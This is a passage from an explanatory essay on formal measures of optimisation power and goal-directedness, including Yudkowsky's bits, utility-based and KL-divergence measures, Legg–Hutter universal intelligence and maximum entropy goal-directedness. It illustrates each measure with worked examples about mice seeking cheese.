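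Repeated attempts raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a mouse runs three trials and gets the cheese in two of them. If we score each trial separately, it earns 2 bits. If we instead treat the three trials as a single event and rank the results by the number of pieces eaten, a random mouse does at least as well in four of the eight equally likely sequences, so it earns only 1 bit. The two methods agree if the mouse gets all three pieces. In general, the score depends on what we count as one outcome, so we have to decide that before we can interpret the bits.

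The score also ignores how much better one outcome is than another, which measures based on utility functions try to put right.

### Recognising an agent by its results

Yudkowsky wanted the score partly to detect minds. The number of bits measures how surprising a result would be if nothing were steering towards it. If an outcome ranks very high on some plausible goal and would hardly ever occur by chance, that is evidence that something was aiming at it.

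An obvious problem is that someone can choose the goal after seeing the outcome. If you toss a coin 30 times, the sequence you get had a probability of about one in a billion, so if some mind had wanted exactly that sequence, the result would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky answers with a version of Occam's razor called *minimum message length*, which here means finding the shortest message that completely describes the tosses. The message may begin with what the mind wants and how good it is at getting it, but that part counts towards the length. Specifying the arbitrary sequence as the goal takes 30 bits, exactly as many as listing the tosses, so assuming a mind doesn't shorten the message. If the coin had come up heads 30 times, the pattern would take far fewer bits to specify.

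Suppose a mouse always gets the cheese. If we treat its moves as random, we need 1 bit per trial to record them. If we first state that it wants cheese and reliably gets it, we need no more bits after that, assuming the receiver knows where the cheese is each time. If that statement takes 20 bits, the two descriptions are equally long after 20 trials, and the one that uses the goal is shorter by another bit with each further trial. When we don't know the goal in advance, we have to use some of the evidence to work out what it is and how good the mouse is at achieving it. Only the remaining evidence can count in favour of there being a goal at all.

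Saving bits is not quite enough, because a description without goals might save just as many. We can say that a coin always lands heads without giving it a desire for heads. Likewise, "it moves to the side with the cheese" covers everything the mouse has done in its small box. According to Yudkowsky, talk of goals is most useful when we can disturb a system so that its next steps are hard to predict but the end result is still easy to predict. If a researcher put a barrier in front of the mouse and the mouse went round it, the rule about sides would fail, but the prediction that it would get the cheese would still hold.

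The test's result depends on who applies it. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict a person's every movement from the mechanics of the brain, without needing to consider their goals.

### Why a surprising result may not favour an agent

A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that the reasoning repeats a well-known mistake about p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that only chance was involved. Optimisation power is the logarithm of such a probability. But evidence for one hypothesis over another depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the actual result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. To compute it, we need to know what to expect from an optimiser as well as from chance.

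The commenter's example is an optimiser that, if it exists, always achieves at least 100 bits. Observing a result worth only 10 bits therefore rules the optimiser out, even though the result looks like strong evidence for it because chance would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts.

Suppose instead that an optimiser's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 bits. The probability that it scores between 10 and 11 bits is then 1/100. If outcomes vary smoothly, chance produces a score in that interval with probability 1/1024 − 1/2048 = 1/2048. The result is therefore about 20 times as likely with the optimiser as without it. That is good evidence, though much weaker than the figure of one in 1,024 suggests.

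The mice show the same gap on a smaller scale. Getting the cheese once is worth 1 bit, but it is only 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely for Mouse A as for the coin-tosser. Missing it is 0.4 times as likely. Eight successes and two failures are about seven times as likely for Mouse A, so after ten trials a cautious observer would lean towards thinking the mouse has a goal but would be far from sure.

Optimisation power still describes how good a result was, but we can't use it directly as a measure of how strong the evidence is for an agent.

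### Easy successes

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter imagines two buttons. One brings about the best possible world and the other produces a taco. Both take the same small effort to press, but the scores are very different. Suppose that, under the baseline, an outcome at least as good as getting the taco has a one in four chance, and the best possible outcome has a one in a billion chance. Then pressing the taco button earns 2 bits and pressing the other earns about 30.

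The baseline could instead be somebody who presses a button at random. The best possible world then has a baseline probability of 1/2 and scores 1 bit, while the taco, now the worse of two outcomes, scores 0. The gap shrinks from 28 bits to 1. The remaining bit is for picking the right button, which is arguably all that the person did, and most of the high score in the first version was due to whoever installed the buttons.

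The same commenter points out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A baseline that makes all outcomes equally likely ignores this difference. One that reflects the surroundings can give more credit for getting a taco in the desert, but building it requires already knowing how hard tacos are to get in each place. The commenter thinks this is nearly all of the original problem.

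The score also doesn't account for the number of attempts. A process that makes 1,024 random attempts and keeps the best will typically score 10 or 11 bits, the same as a skilled person who gets an equally good result on the first try. One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained about this omission, and another asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth, which also lets people reach unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain. His post ends by defining intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, and the score measures only the optimisation part.

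He defended leaving effort out by arguing that difficulty depends on who is searching. A problem that natural selection can't solve may be trivial for a person, and chess might be trivial for a mind much greater than ours. People also build their own abilities into the baseline without noticing. A solution that seems obvious to us feels probable, so we give little credit for it, although a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it. Yudkowsky suggests that people say machines aren't intelligent at all partly because they compare them with what any person could do, and most of the machines' achievements don't exceed that baseline.

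### Choosing the baseline

How much this choice matters is easy to see with the mice, whose behaviour is the same in every row below:

| Baseline | Chance of the cheese under the baseline | Score of Mouse A and Mouse B |
|---|---|---|
| A typical mouse that succeeds 70% of the time | 0.7 | 0.41 bits |
| A mouse that tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.8 bits |
| A sleeping mouse, to which the cheese occasionally rolls | 1/1024 | 8 bits |
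| No mouse | 0 | Infinite |

The first baseline is useful for testing whether these mice are unusually good, the second for testing whether they do better than chance, and the third for measuring how much difference being awake makes. The last baseline gives an infinite score to any mouse that ever gets the cheese.

Counting outcomes still involves a choice, because the count depends on which outcomes are listed. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and an enormous number in which they break in different ways. Anyone who prefers the laws to hold then looks like an extremely powerful optimiser. The commenter concludes that every such measure relies on some assumption about what would have happened otherwise, and that the assumption is only hidden in measures presented as objective.

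Knowing exactly how the tidying robot works doesn't reduce its optimisation power. The baseline is what you would expect of the room without the robot, so the score doesn't fall to zero even if you wrote the robot's program yourself and the tidy room doesn't surprise you. If you become more certain that the room would have stayed untidy without the robot, the score goes up.

But this reply assumes we can imagine the world without the robot. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agency, doubts that we can always do this without first finding the agent. He uses an example of Yudkowsky's in which a friend drives you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict any of the turns, yet you are confident you will arrive. To measure your friend's optimisation power, you might compare the drive with one in which every turn is random.

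To get the random drive that serves as the baseline, you have to forget that your friend is steering but remember everything else, such as the layout of the roads and how cars work. If you used everything you know, the turns would vary between the journeys you imagined, but nearly all of them would end at the airport, because you know she is trying to get there. To forget the right thing, you must already have identified which part of the world is the agent. Demski concludes that the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for discovering one. He grants that people often do this selective forgetting easily, but doubts that anybody could write down a general procedure for it that didn't include a way of detecting agents.

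### What an experiment can settle

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott replies that the baseline can be measured rather than imagined. An experimenter sets up a messy room, puts the robot in it and records what happens, then sets the room up the same way without the robot and records what happens again. The baseline is then an observed frequency, which answers the complaint that the score only describes somebody's beliefs. For a robot in a room, this also answers most of Demski's complaint, because anybody can take the robot out.

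Counting requires a lot of rooms, however. If 100 rooms without the robot all stay untidy, we can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a tidy room is below about 3%, which supports a score of at least 5 bits. To support 11 bits with the same confidence, we would need about 6,000 untidy rooms in a row. High scores therefore nearly always rely on a model of the baseline rather than a count. We can only use a model for events that nobody can repeat, such as the founding of a city.

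The experiment also doesn't specify what should replace the system. If we remove the friend from the car, it stays parked, and the chance of reaching the airport is close to zero. If we replace her with a taxi driver, the car arrives as reliably as before, and she gets hardly any credit. Replacing her with random turns gives a result somewhere in between. All three are valid controlled experiments. Replacing the system may also change how others behave. For example, a flatmate who sees that there is no robot may tidy the room herself, which raises the separate problem of dividing credit among several agents.

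Demski's objection still applies where an agent's boundaries are unclear. An experimenter can remove a robot because it is a solid object that somebody built for a purpose. It is much less obvious what to remove to measure the optimisation power of a market, an ant colony, or part of a large computer program that may or may not be pursuing a goal. Removing one piece after another to see which removals make the good outcome rare would not be enough alone to identify the agent. Taking away the robot's battery or locking its door would also leave the room untidy, although neither the battery nor the unlocked door has the goal of tidying it.

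### Optimisation without an agent

Alex Altair, who has tried to make Yudkowsky's idea more mathematically rigorous, thinks it was never a measure of agency. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, he separates optimisation from agency. Optimisation, in his sense, occurs when the state of a system moves up an ordering over time. Nothing in the system has to represent the ordering or want anything. Natural selection qualifies, and so does *gradient descent*, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their error.

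In one of Altair's examples, somebody sends many simple probes to a planet hidden under cloud. The probes land all over the surface, but most then roll a long way to the bottom of craters, where they gather in clusters. An observer who expected each probe to stay where it landed would find this result very improbable, and so would credit the probes with many bits for reaching low ground. The result would not surprise an observer who knew about the craters.

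Since optimisation is movement, Altair measures it as the final state's score minus the initial state's score. In the example with eight equally likely outcomes, moving from the fifth best to the second best gives 2 − 0.68 = 1.32 bits. Moving back gives −1.32 bits, and staying put gives zero. Unlike the original score, this difference can be negative, so it can show that a system made things worse.

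For Altair, an agent is a special kind of optimiser that chooses among actions whose results are uncertain. Suppose five states are ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. One action leads to B with probability 30% and to D with probability 70%. The other leads to A with probability 40% and to E with probability 60%. The ranking alone doesn't settle which action is better. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions have an expected utility of 2.4. A slightly higher value for E would make the second action better, and a slightly lower value for A would make the first better. An agent therefore needs a utility function to compare such gambles, whereas gradient descent, in Altair's view, just moves downhill.

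Several people in the discussion doubted that the distinction is so sharp. One noted that a system could pick an action by some other means, such as drawing lots, without comparing the gambles. Another argued that everything has a utility function in a trivial sense, as Dennett's lectern does. A third suggested that a rolling ball could have numerical preferences too. If it ends up in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, we could say that it gives the large hole twice the weight. The same commenter admitted that this becomes circular if we then use those weights to measure how well the ball optimises. Altair replied only that he had never needed the weights in studying optimisation.

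Even if the line is blurred, optimisation power alone can't identify agents. On a floor that always tilted towards the cheese, a marble would reach it every time and score a full bit, more than Mouse A or Mouse B, even though the marble, unlike the mice, has no options. The mouse's box also can't show whether a mouse is an agent in Altair's sense. With only two outcomes, any mouse that prefers cheese to no cheese should take the action that makes cheese more likely, however much it values the cheese. How much it values the cheese would matter only if the box also held a larger piece that was harder to reach.

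## Measures that count the size of a gain

Optimisation power depends only on how outcomes rank, so it can rate an action with lower expected utility above one with higher expected utility. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely under the baseline and have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action leads to the 3 for certain, and another leads to the 0 or the 4 with equal probability. The first action has the higher expected utility, 3 against 2, but it scores only log₂(3/2) = 0.58 bits. The second scores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits if it leads to the 4 and nothing if it leads to the 0, for an average of 0.79 bits.

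The baseline has an expected utility of 2.33, so an agent that takes the gamble does worse than if it had left things alone. But the baseline's average optimisation power is 0.72 bits, so the harmful action scores above the baseline and the helpful one scores below it.

To avoid this, a measure has to use utilities, but utilities have no natural unit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore counts utility from the worst outcome upwards. Its measure is the negative logarithm of the share of the baseline's expected utility, counted this way, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred. Rescaling the utilities or adding a constant doesn't change the result. However, the measure still wrongly ranks the gamble above the sure 3. The outcomes worth 3 and 4 supply all of the baseline's utility, so the sure 3 scores 0 bits. The outcome worth 4 supplies 4/7 of it and scores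 0.81 bits, so the gamble averages 0.40. In the mouse's box, the cheese supplies all of the utility, so even a mouse that never misses scores 0.

The post drops the idea for another reason, which is that the score depends on the worst outcome even if that outcome never happens. Adding a fourth outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero changes the score of the sure 3 from 0 to 0.58 bits. (The post claims that such additions push scores towards zero. By its own definition they do the opposite, and scores rise towards ordinary optimisation power.)

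### Six requirements

MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote that post, went on to list what a good measure should satisfy. Call the baseline distribution p, the distribution that results from action a p_a, the utility function u, and the expected utility under p E_p(u). The measure OP(p, p_a, u) should then meet six requirements:

| Requirement | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
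| Continuity | Small changes in the probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly | OP is continuous in p, p_a and u |
| Scaling | Multiplying all utilities by a positive number changes nothing | OP(p, p_a, αu) = OP(p, p_a, u) for α > 0 |
| Shifting | Adding a constant to all utilities changes nothing | OP(p, p_a, u + β) = OP(p, p_a, u) |
| Zero | An action that leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero | OP = 0 if E_pₐ(u) = E_p(u) |
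| Monotonicity | An action with higher expected utility scores higher | OP(p, p_a, u) > OP(p, p_b, u) if E_pₐ(u) > E_p_b(u) |
| Averaging | A random mix of two actions scores the average of their scores | OP(p, λp_a + (1−λ)p_b, u) = λOP(p, p_a, u) + (1−λ)OP(p, p_b, u) for λ from 0 to 1 |

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted an action's score to be an average over single outcomes, by analogy with entropy in information theory. They added an informal seventh requirement, that the measure be "interesting and not weird". We should learn something from it that we could not easily see from the utilities alone.

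Optimisation power meets the scaling, shifting and averaging requirements and fails the other three. The earlier examples of the sure 3 and the gamble show that it fails zero and monotonicity. It fails continuity because a tie changes the ranking abruptly. Getting the outcome worth 4 scores 1.58 bits if the next-best outcome is worth less than 4, even 3.999, but 0.58 bits if that outcome is also worth 4.

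Altair once tentatively suggested dividing the change in expected utility by the size of the expected utility. When adapted to compare against a baseline, this measure fails only the shifting requirement, but the failure is serious. If cheese is worth 1 to a mouse and no cheese is worth 0, the coin-tossing baseline has an expected utility of 0.5 and Mouse A gains 0.3 over it, for a score of 0.6. If the values are 1 and −1 instead, the baseline's expected utility is zero and the score is infinite, although the mouse's preferences are the same.

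One commenter disputed the list by comparing two ways to pursue the goal of maximising income: getting a menial job, and robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it. The job pays more, but the robbery is harder, so the commenter asked why it should need less optimisation. Someone replied that perhaps only useful optimisation deserves credit, and that being able to rob banks is less impressive if you neither enjoy it nor make much money from it. This seems right for a measure of *effective* action, though the robber might well score higher on a measure of skill.

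### Why the requirements lead back to expected utility

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel then proved, in their Proposition 1, that a measure meets all six requirements only if it is the expected value of a utility function that is equivalent to u and has its zero set at the baseline.

The averaging requirement implies that an action's score is the expected value of some function f that gives each possible outcome a score.

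By monotonicity, f puts every gamble in the same order as u does. A classic theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies that two utility functions which order all gambles alike differ only by a positive multiple and a constant. So f = ku + c for some k > 0. The zero requirement fixes the constant, because the baseline itself must score zero. What remains is

OP(p, p_a, u) = k × [E_pₐ(u) − E_p(u)]

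The multiple k may depend on the baseline and the utility function, but not on the action. The only other constraints are that k must halve when all the utilities double, because of the scaling requirement, and that it cannot jump suddenly, because of continuity.

One choice is to divide the gain in expected utility by the difference between the best and worst utilities. The sure 3 then scores (3 − 2.33)/4 = 0.17 and the gamble −0.08, so the order and signs are right. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, Mouse A and Mouse B each gain 0.6 over the coin-tosser and score 0.6/2 = 0.3, while a perfect mouse scores 0.5. But this only rescales the gain, and the scale depends on which outcomes we list. Adding an outcome with utility −1,000 that never happens cuts the score of the sure 3 from 0.17 to 0.0007.

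The proposition doesn't rule out a cleverer choice of k that reveals something new, but MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel take the proposition as moderately strong evidence that no such choice exists. They conclude that one of the requirements probably has to be dropped.

### Utility as description length

Bits have a fixed meaning, so it would help if we could convert utility into bits. John Wentworth showed in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) that maximising expected utility is equivalent to minimising the length of the world's description in a suitable code.

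An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more likely outcomes. Morse code, for example, uses one dot for the common letter "e" and four symbols for the rare letter "j". A code designed for a distribution q uses log₂(1/q(x)) bits for outcome x. Wentworth designs the code for the world the agent wants rather than the world as it is. If a finished house is likely under q and a pile of lumber is unlikely, a builder shortens the description of the world by turning the lumber into a house.

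Any utility function over a finite number of outcomes yields such a code. In base 2, we can set

q(x) = 2^u(x) / Σ 2^u(y)

where the sum runs over all outcomes y. The description of x then takes log₂ Σ 2^u(y) − u(x) bits. The first term is the same for every outcome, so each extra unit of utility saves exactly one bit.

In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, the sum is 1 + 8 + 16 = 25, and the three descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The sure 3 takes 1.64 bits and the gamble takes 2.64 on average. This 1-bit difference equals the difference in expected utility. If we double the utilities to 0, 6 and 8, the agent's preferences stay the same, but the difference becomes 2 bits. The number of bits therefore depends on the scale we chose for the utilities. Wentworth himself notes that each utility function corresponds to a family of codes, one for each positive multiple. *Towards Measures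 of Optimisation* points out that the equivalence is exact but doesn't give us a way to measure optimisation in bits.

The equivalence does allow a useful decomposition. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

D(r ‖ q) = Σ r(x) log₂ [ r(x) / q(x) ]

The divergence of r from q is the average number of extra bits needed when outcomes follow r but the code was designed for q. It is zero only when the two are identical, and swapping r and q generally changes the result. The average description length under an action is the entropy of its outcomes plus their divergence from q. An agent can therefore shorten the description by making the world more predictable or more like the target. The sure 3 and the gamble both diverge from the target by 1.64 bits, so the gamble is worse only because its unpredictability adds 1 bit.

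If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the target distribution gives cheese a probability of 0.8, which is the success rate of Mouse A and Mouse B. Both match the target exactly, but a mouse that always gets the cheese has a shorter average description than either because its results never vary. If we write the same preferences as 1 and 0, the target probability becomes 2/3, and Mouse A and Mouse B no longer match it. So how close an agent comes to its target also depends on the arbitrary unit.

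A commenter on *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* points out that the construction assumes a finite world. If utility rises by one with each paperclip and the number of paperclips is unlimited, the sum in the denominator is infinite. Wentworth replies that we can still compare two outcomes by the difference in how many bits they take to describe.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

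Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agency, proposed dropping the averaging requirement instead. He starts with disturbance, which is how far an action moves the world from its baseline, whether or not the change serves any goal. An agent gets credit only for the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least the same expected utility, and any disturbance beyond that counts as waste.

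With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance, the score of an action that improves on the baseline is

min D(p ‖ p′), over all distributions p′ with E_p′(u) ≥ E_pₐ(u)

This measure uses utilities only to decide which distributions are good enough, so the score doesn't depend on the unit of utility. If an action makes things worse, its score is the negative of the smallest disturbance that would restore the baseline's expected utility.

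The baseline gives the outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 a probability of 1/3 each. The closest distribution with an expected utility of 3 gives them probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and its distance from the baseline, 0.14 bits, is the score of the sure 3. The action itself changed the distribution far more, since it made two possible outcomes impossible, but the agent gets no credit for that. The gamble is worse than the baseline, but it scores only −0.02 bits because a slight shift of probability towards the 4 would make it as good. The measure therefore ranks the sure 3 above the gamble, as it should.

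The mice have only two possible outcomes, so the nearest distribution that does as well as theirs is the one they actually produce. Both mice therefore score

0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.2) = 0.32 bits

The coin-tosser scores zero, as a baseline should.

Garrabrant's measure fails the averaging requirement. A mouse that behaves like Mouse A half the time and tosses a coin otherwise gets the cheese 65% of the time and scores 0.07 bits, although the average of Mouse A's score and a coin-tossing mouse's score is 0.16 bits. Because scores don't average, the measure can score how well a mouse does over many trials but not a single outcome. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel compare this to having entropy without information, and think that people who never cared for the analogy with information theory may not mind.

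A mouse that gets the cheese 99% of the time scores 2.33 bits, but one that always gets it has an infinite score, because the divergence is infinite when p′ gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under the baseline. Garrabrant's idea also allows other measures of disturbance. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence would give Mouse A and Mouse B 0.28 bits each and a perfect mouse exactly 1 bit. This approach requires choosing a measure of disturbance instead of a unit of utility, and that choice affects the results.

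### Comparison with other policies

One can also avoid the unit by ranking policies instead of outcomes. Each policy has an expected utility, and comparing two expected utilities requires no unit. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, define a score of this kind:

g = −log Pr [ Loss(π) ≤ Loss(G\*) ], with π drawn at random from ξ

G\* is the policy that the agent's program carries out. Loss is the reverse of utility, so lower is better. Each policy's loss is an expected value given certain beliefs about the world. The baseline ξ is a distribution over policies. The score, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn from ξ would do at least as well as G\*. This is optimisation power measured over policies instead of outcomes.

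This puts the sure 3 and the gamble in the right order whatever the baseline. Any policy with an expected utility of at least 3 also has one of at least 2, so matching the sure 3 can't be easier than matching the gamble.

A mouse that reacts to the position of the cheese has four deterministic policies: always go left, always go right, go towards the cheese, or go away from it. On the firm floor, these get the cheese 50%, 50%, 100% and 0% of the time. On the slippery floor, the rates are 50%, 50%, 80% and 20%. If all four are equally likely, only one in four does at least as well as Mouse A, and the same is true of Mouse B, so each scores 2 bits. (Kosoy and Appel define the score for agents that don't act at random, but the comparison works for Mouse A too.)

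A mouse on the firm floor would also score 2 bits if it succeeded 51% of the time, or every time. The score depends on the share of rival policies that do worse than the agent. A tie doesn't count as doing worse, so an improvement raises the score only if the agent then beats more rivals. With only four rivals, most improvements don't change the score.

Adding rival policies that act at random makes the score finer and separates the two mice, which both get the cheese 80% of the time. Suppose each random policy has one chance of heading for the cheese when the cheese is on the left and another when it is on the right, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. On the firm floor, 8% of such policies do at least as well as Mouse A, which therefore scores 3.6 bits. On the slippery floor, no policy can do better than Mouse B, and the chance of drawing one that does as well is zero, so Mouse B's score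 is infinite.

The score still depends on the baseline, as it did for optimisation power. Kosoy and Appel suggest a *simplicity prior*, which gives more probability to policies that short programs can carry out. If no short program does as well as the agent, the score is high. Changing the programming language can change this baseline, but if the beliefs and losses are held fixed, the score changes by at most a constant number of bits that doesn't depend on the agent.

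Their theory also restricts which preferences the formula can score. In it, the agent is part of the physical universe, and the agent's losses depend on which computations the universe runs. The mathematics requires that running more computations never makes things worse. The destruction of everything is therefore always the worst possible outcome, and a selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst thing that can happen to it. Kosoy and Appel call this odd, since people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing, and they leave the problem open. Comparing policies does not depend on this part of the theory, as the mice show.

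### Success across many environments

All these scores concern one goal in one setting, so a device built for a single task could do well on any of them. In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) instead define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The reward defines the goal. In one example, a player guesses the number of heads in repeated tosses of two coins and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. A more intelligent player also watches for signs that the coins are biased and changes its guess if they are.

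Legg and Hutter require the total reward from any environment to be at most 1. This gives all goals a common scale, by stipulation. The score of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

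There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, appealing to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but that is a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

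Occam's razor can fail in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner offers you banknotes one at a time. Saying "yes" wins each of the first twelve notes, but at the thirteenth he shoots anybody who says "yes". A less intelligent player who says "no" by mistake survives. Legg and Hutter think "yes" was still the intelligent answer, so they reward good reasoning on average rather than in every environment.

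In Legg and Hutter's framework, the floor is part of the environment, so we can distinguish the mice by testing each one on both floors. Mouse B always chooses the right direction, and gets the cheese 100% of the time on the firm floor and 80% on the slippery one. Mouse A gets it 80% of the time on the firm floor and 68% on the slippery one. If we weight the floors equally, Mouse B averages 90% and Mouse A 74%.

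But suppose we also include two environments in which the mouse is rewarded for *missing* the cheese. If both mice keep chasing it, each averages 50% over the four environments, no better than the coin-tosser. Mouse B loses as much in the new environments as it gained in the old ones. To score above 50%, a mouse would have to notice which behaviour is rewarded and adapt. The Legg–Hutter score therefore measures the ability to pursue whatever goal the environment sets, and a system with one fixed goal can score badly however well it pursues that goal.

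### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the *reference machine* that runs it. For many purposes this hardly matters, because a program can include a translator from one language to another, so changing the language changes all complexities by at most a constant. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the change therefore adds at most a constant number of mistakes to a standard method of predicting sequences. But the Legg–Hutter score uses complexity as an exponent when weighting environments, so an environment whose description becomes 20 bits shorter gets about a million times as much weight.

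Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent that doesn't act at random, some reference machine gives it a score close to zero. The machine puts 99.9% of the total weight on an environment in which the agent's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. It divides the rest among all other environments. On that machine, the agent scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

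The argument applies even to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that by design gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine. Conversely, any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective.

Such machines may seem contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural one. An attempt from 2010 looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but none exists. Another option is to allow only machines that need a short translator to and from some standard machine, but this still requires choosing the standard machine.

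Short translators don't give much protection either. Leike and Hutter construct a machine on which AIXI sticks to an arbitrary policy because it expects endless punishment for deviating, as long as it expects the policy to earn more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. Ordinary programs need only about 10 extra bits to run on that machine.

Even people who agree on the machine can dispute the weights. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity below 100 bits, although almost all environments are above that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The score is also hard to use in practice. Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that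 a computer can calculate it only in the limit, so turning it into a usable test is not straightforward.

A tester who picks a finite set of tasks avoids the uncomputable sum but has to choose the weights directly. This may be more transparent, because anyone can see the weights and argue about them.

### Achievement per unit of resources

The Legg–Hutter score doesn't measure the resources needed to succeed. Leike and Hutter show that an ordinary program can get arbitrarily close to the score of AIXI, the ideal agent, by storing AIXI's early moves in a table and then repeating any fixed action. Such a program only looks up answers that somebody else had to find.

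Yudkowsky defines intelligence as *efficient* optimisation across many domains, which means dividing what a system achieves by the resources it uses. If attempts are the resource, a skilled person who achieves a 10-bit result on the first try scores 10 bits per attempt, while a random search that takes 1,024 attempts to find an equally good result scores only about 0.01.

Dividing bits by the resources used requires choosing which resource to count, and a system that uses little time may use a lot of energy. Bits also grow slowly with effort, since doubling the number of random attempts adds only about one bit. If outcomes vary smoothly, a single random attempt averages 1.44 bits, and the best of 1,024 averages 10.8. The single attempt yields more than a hundred times as many bits per attempt, although it involves no optimisation. The ratio is therefore more informative when the systems being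 compared had the same resources available or reached the same result.

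## How well a goal explains behaviour

Dennett's test compares how well we can predict a system's choices with and without supposing that it has a goal. MacDermott and colleagues turned this test into a number, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which is high when a goal predicts the system's decisions much better than random guessing does. Unlike measures of achievement, which are based on results, MEG can be high for a system that often fails.

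### From a goal to a prediction

Computing MEG starts with a causal model, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. For the mouse's box, the variables are the position of the cheese, the direction the mouse chooses, and whether it gets the cheese. The analyst picks one variable as the decision and another as the target, then supposes that the mouse is trying to maximise some utility function of the target. Here the decision is the direction, the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, and the utility is +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.

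The analyst then needs to predict what a mouse with this goal would do. MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success that a policy could reach, from the worst to the best. If they predicted only the best choices, a single mistake would refute the prediction, and only perfect agents could count as having goals. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it, meaning the one with the highest entropy. For example, the most random policy that chooses correctly 80% of the time is right 80% of the time whether the cheese is on the left or the right. A mouse could also reach 80% by always being right when the cheese is on the left and being right 60% of the time when it is on the right, but nothing in the goal explains why the sides should differ.

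The last step is to find which of these policies best predicts the real behaviour and to subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability. Accuracy here means the average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to the decision actually taken. As a formula:

MEG(π) = max over q of E_π [ Σ ( log q(d | o) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the policy the system follows, and q ranges over the most random policies at each level of success. The sum runs over the system's decisions. For each decision, d is the option the system takes, o is what it observes beforehand and n is the number of options. E_π is the average over everything that can happen when the system follows π.

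For a single decision, the most random policies all have the same form:

q(d | o) = exp(β × E[U | d, o]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, o])

E[U | d, o] is the expected utility of option d, and the sum runs over all the options d′. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. When β is zero, all options are equally likely. As β rises, better options become more likely, and an infinite β means always choosing the best. Negative values make worse options more likely. Trying every level of success therefore amounts to trying every value of β.

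### Scoring the mice

For Mouse A, going towards the cheese has utility +1 and going away has −1. If β is ln 2, or about 0.69, then exp(β) is 2 and exp(−β) is 1/2, so the predicted probability of going towards the cheese is 2/2.5 = 0.8. This is exactly what Mouse A does, so no other β predicts it better. The accuracy is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A uniform guess has an accuracy of ln 0.5 = −0.69, so Mouse A scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits.

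Mouse B slips after choosing, so going towards the cheese has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and going away has −0.6. But it always chooses the better option, so an infinite β predicts every choice with certainty. Mouse B therefore scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, which is the maximum for a choice between two options.

| | Empowerment | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse A (chooses wrongly 20% of the time) | 1 bit | 0.28 bits |
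| Mouse B (slips 20% of the time) | 0.28 bits | 1 bit |
| Coin-tossing mouse, firm floor | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Perfect mouse, firm floor | 1 bit | 1 bit |

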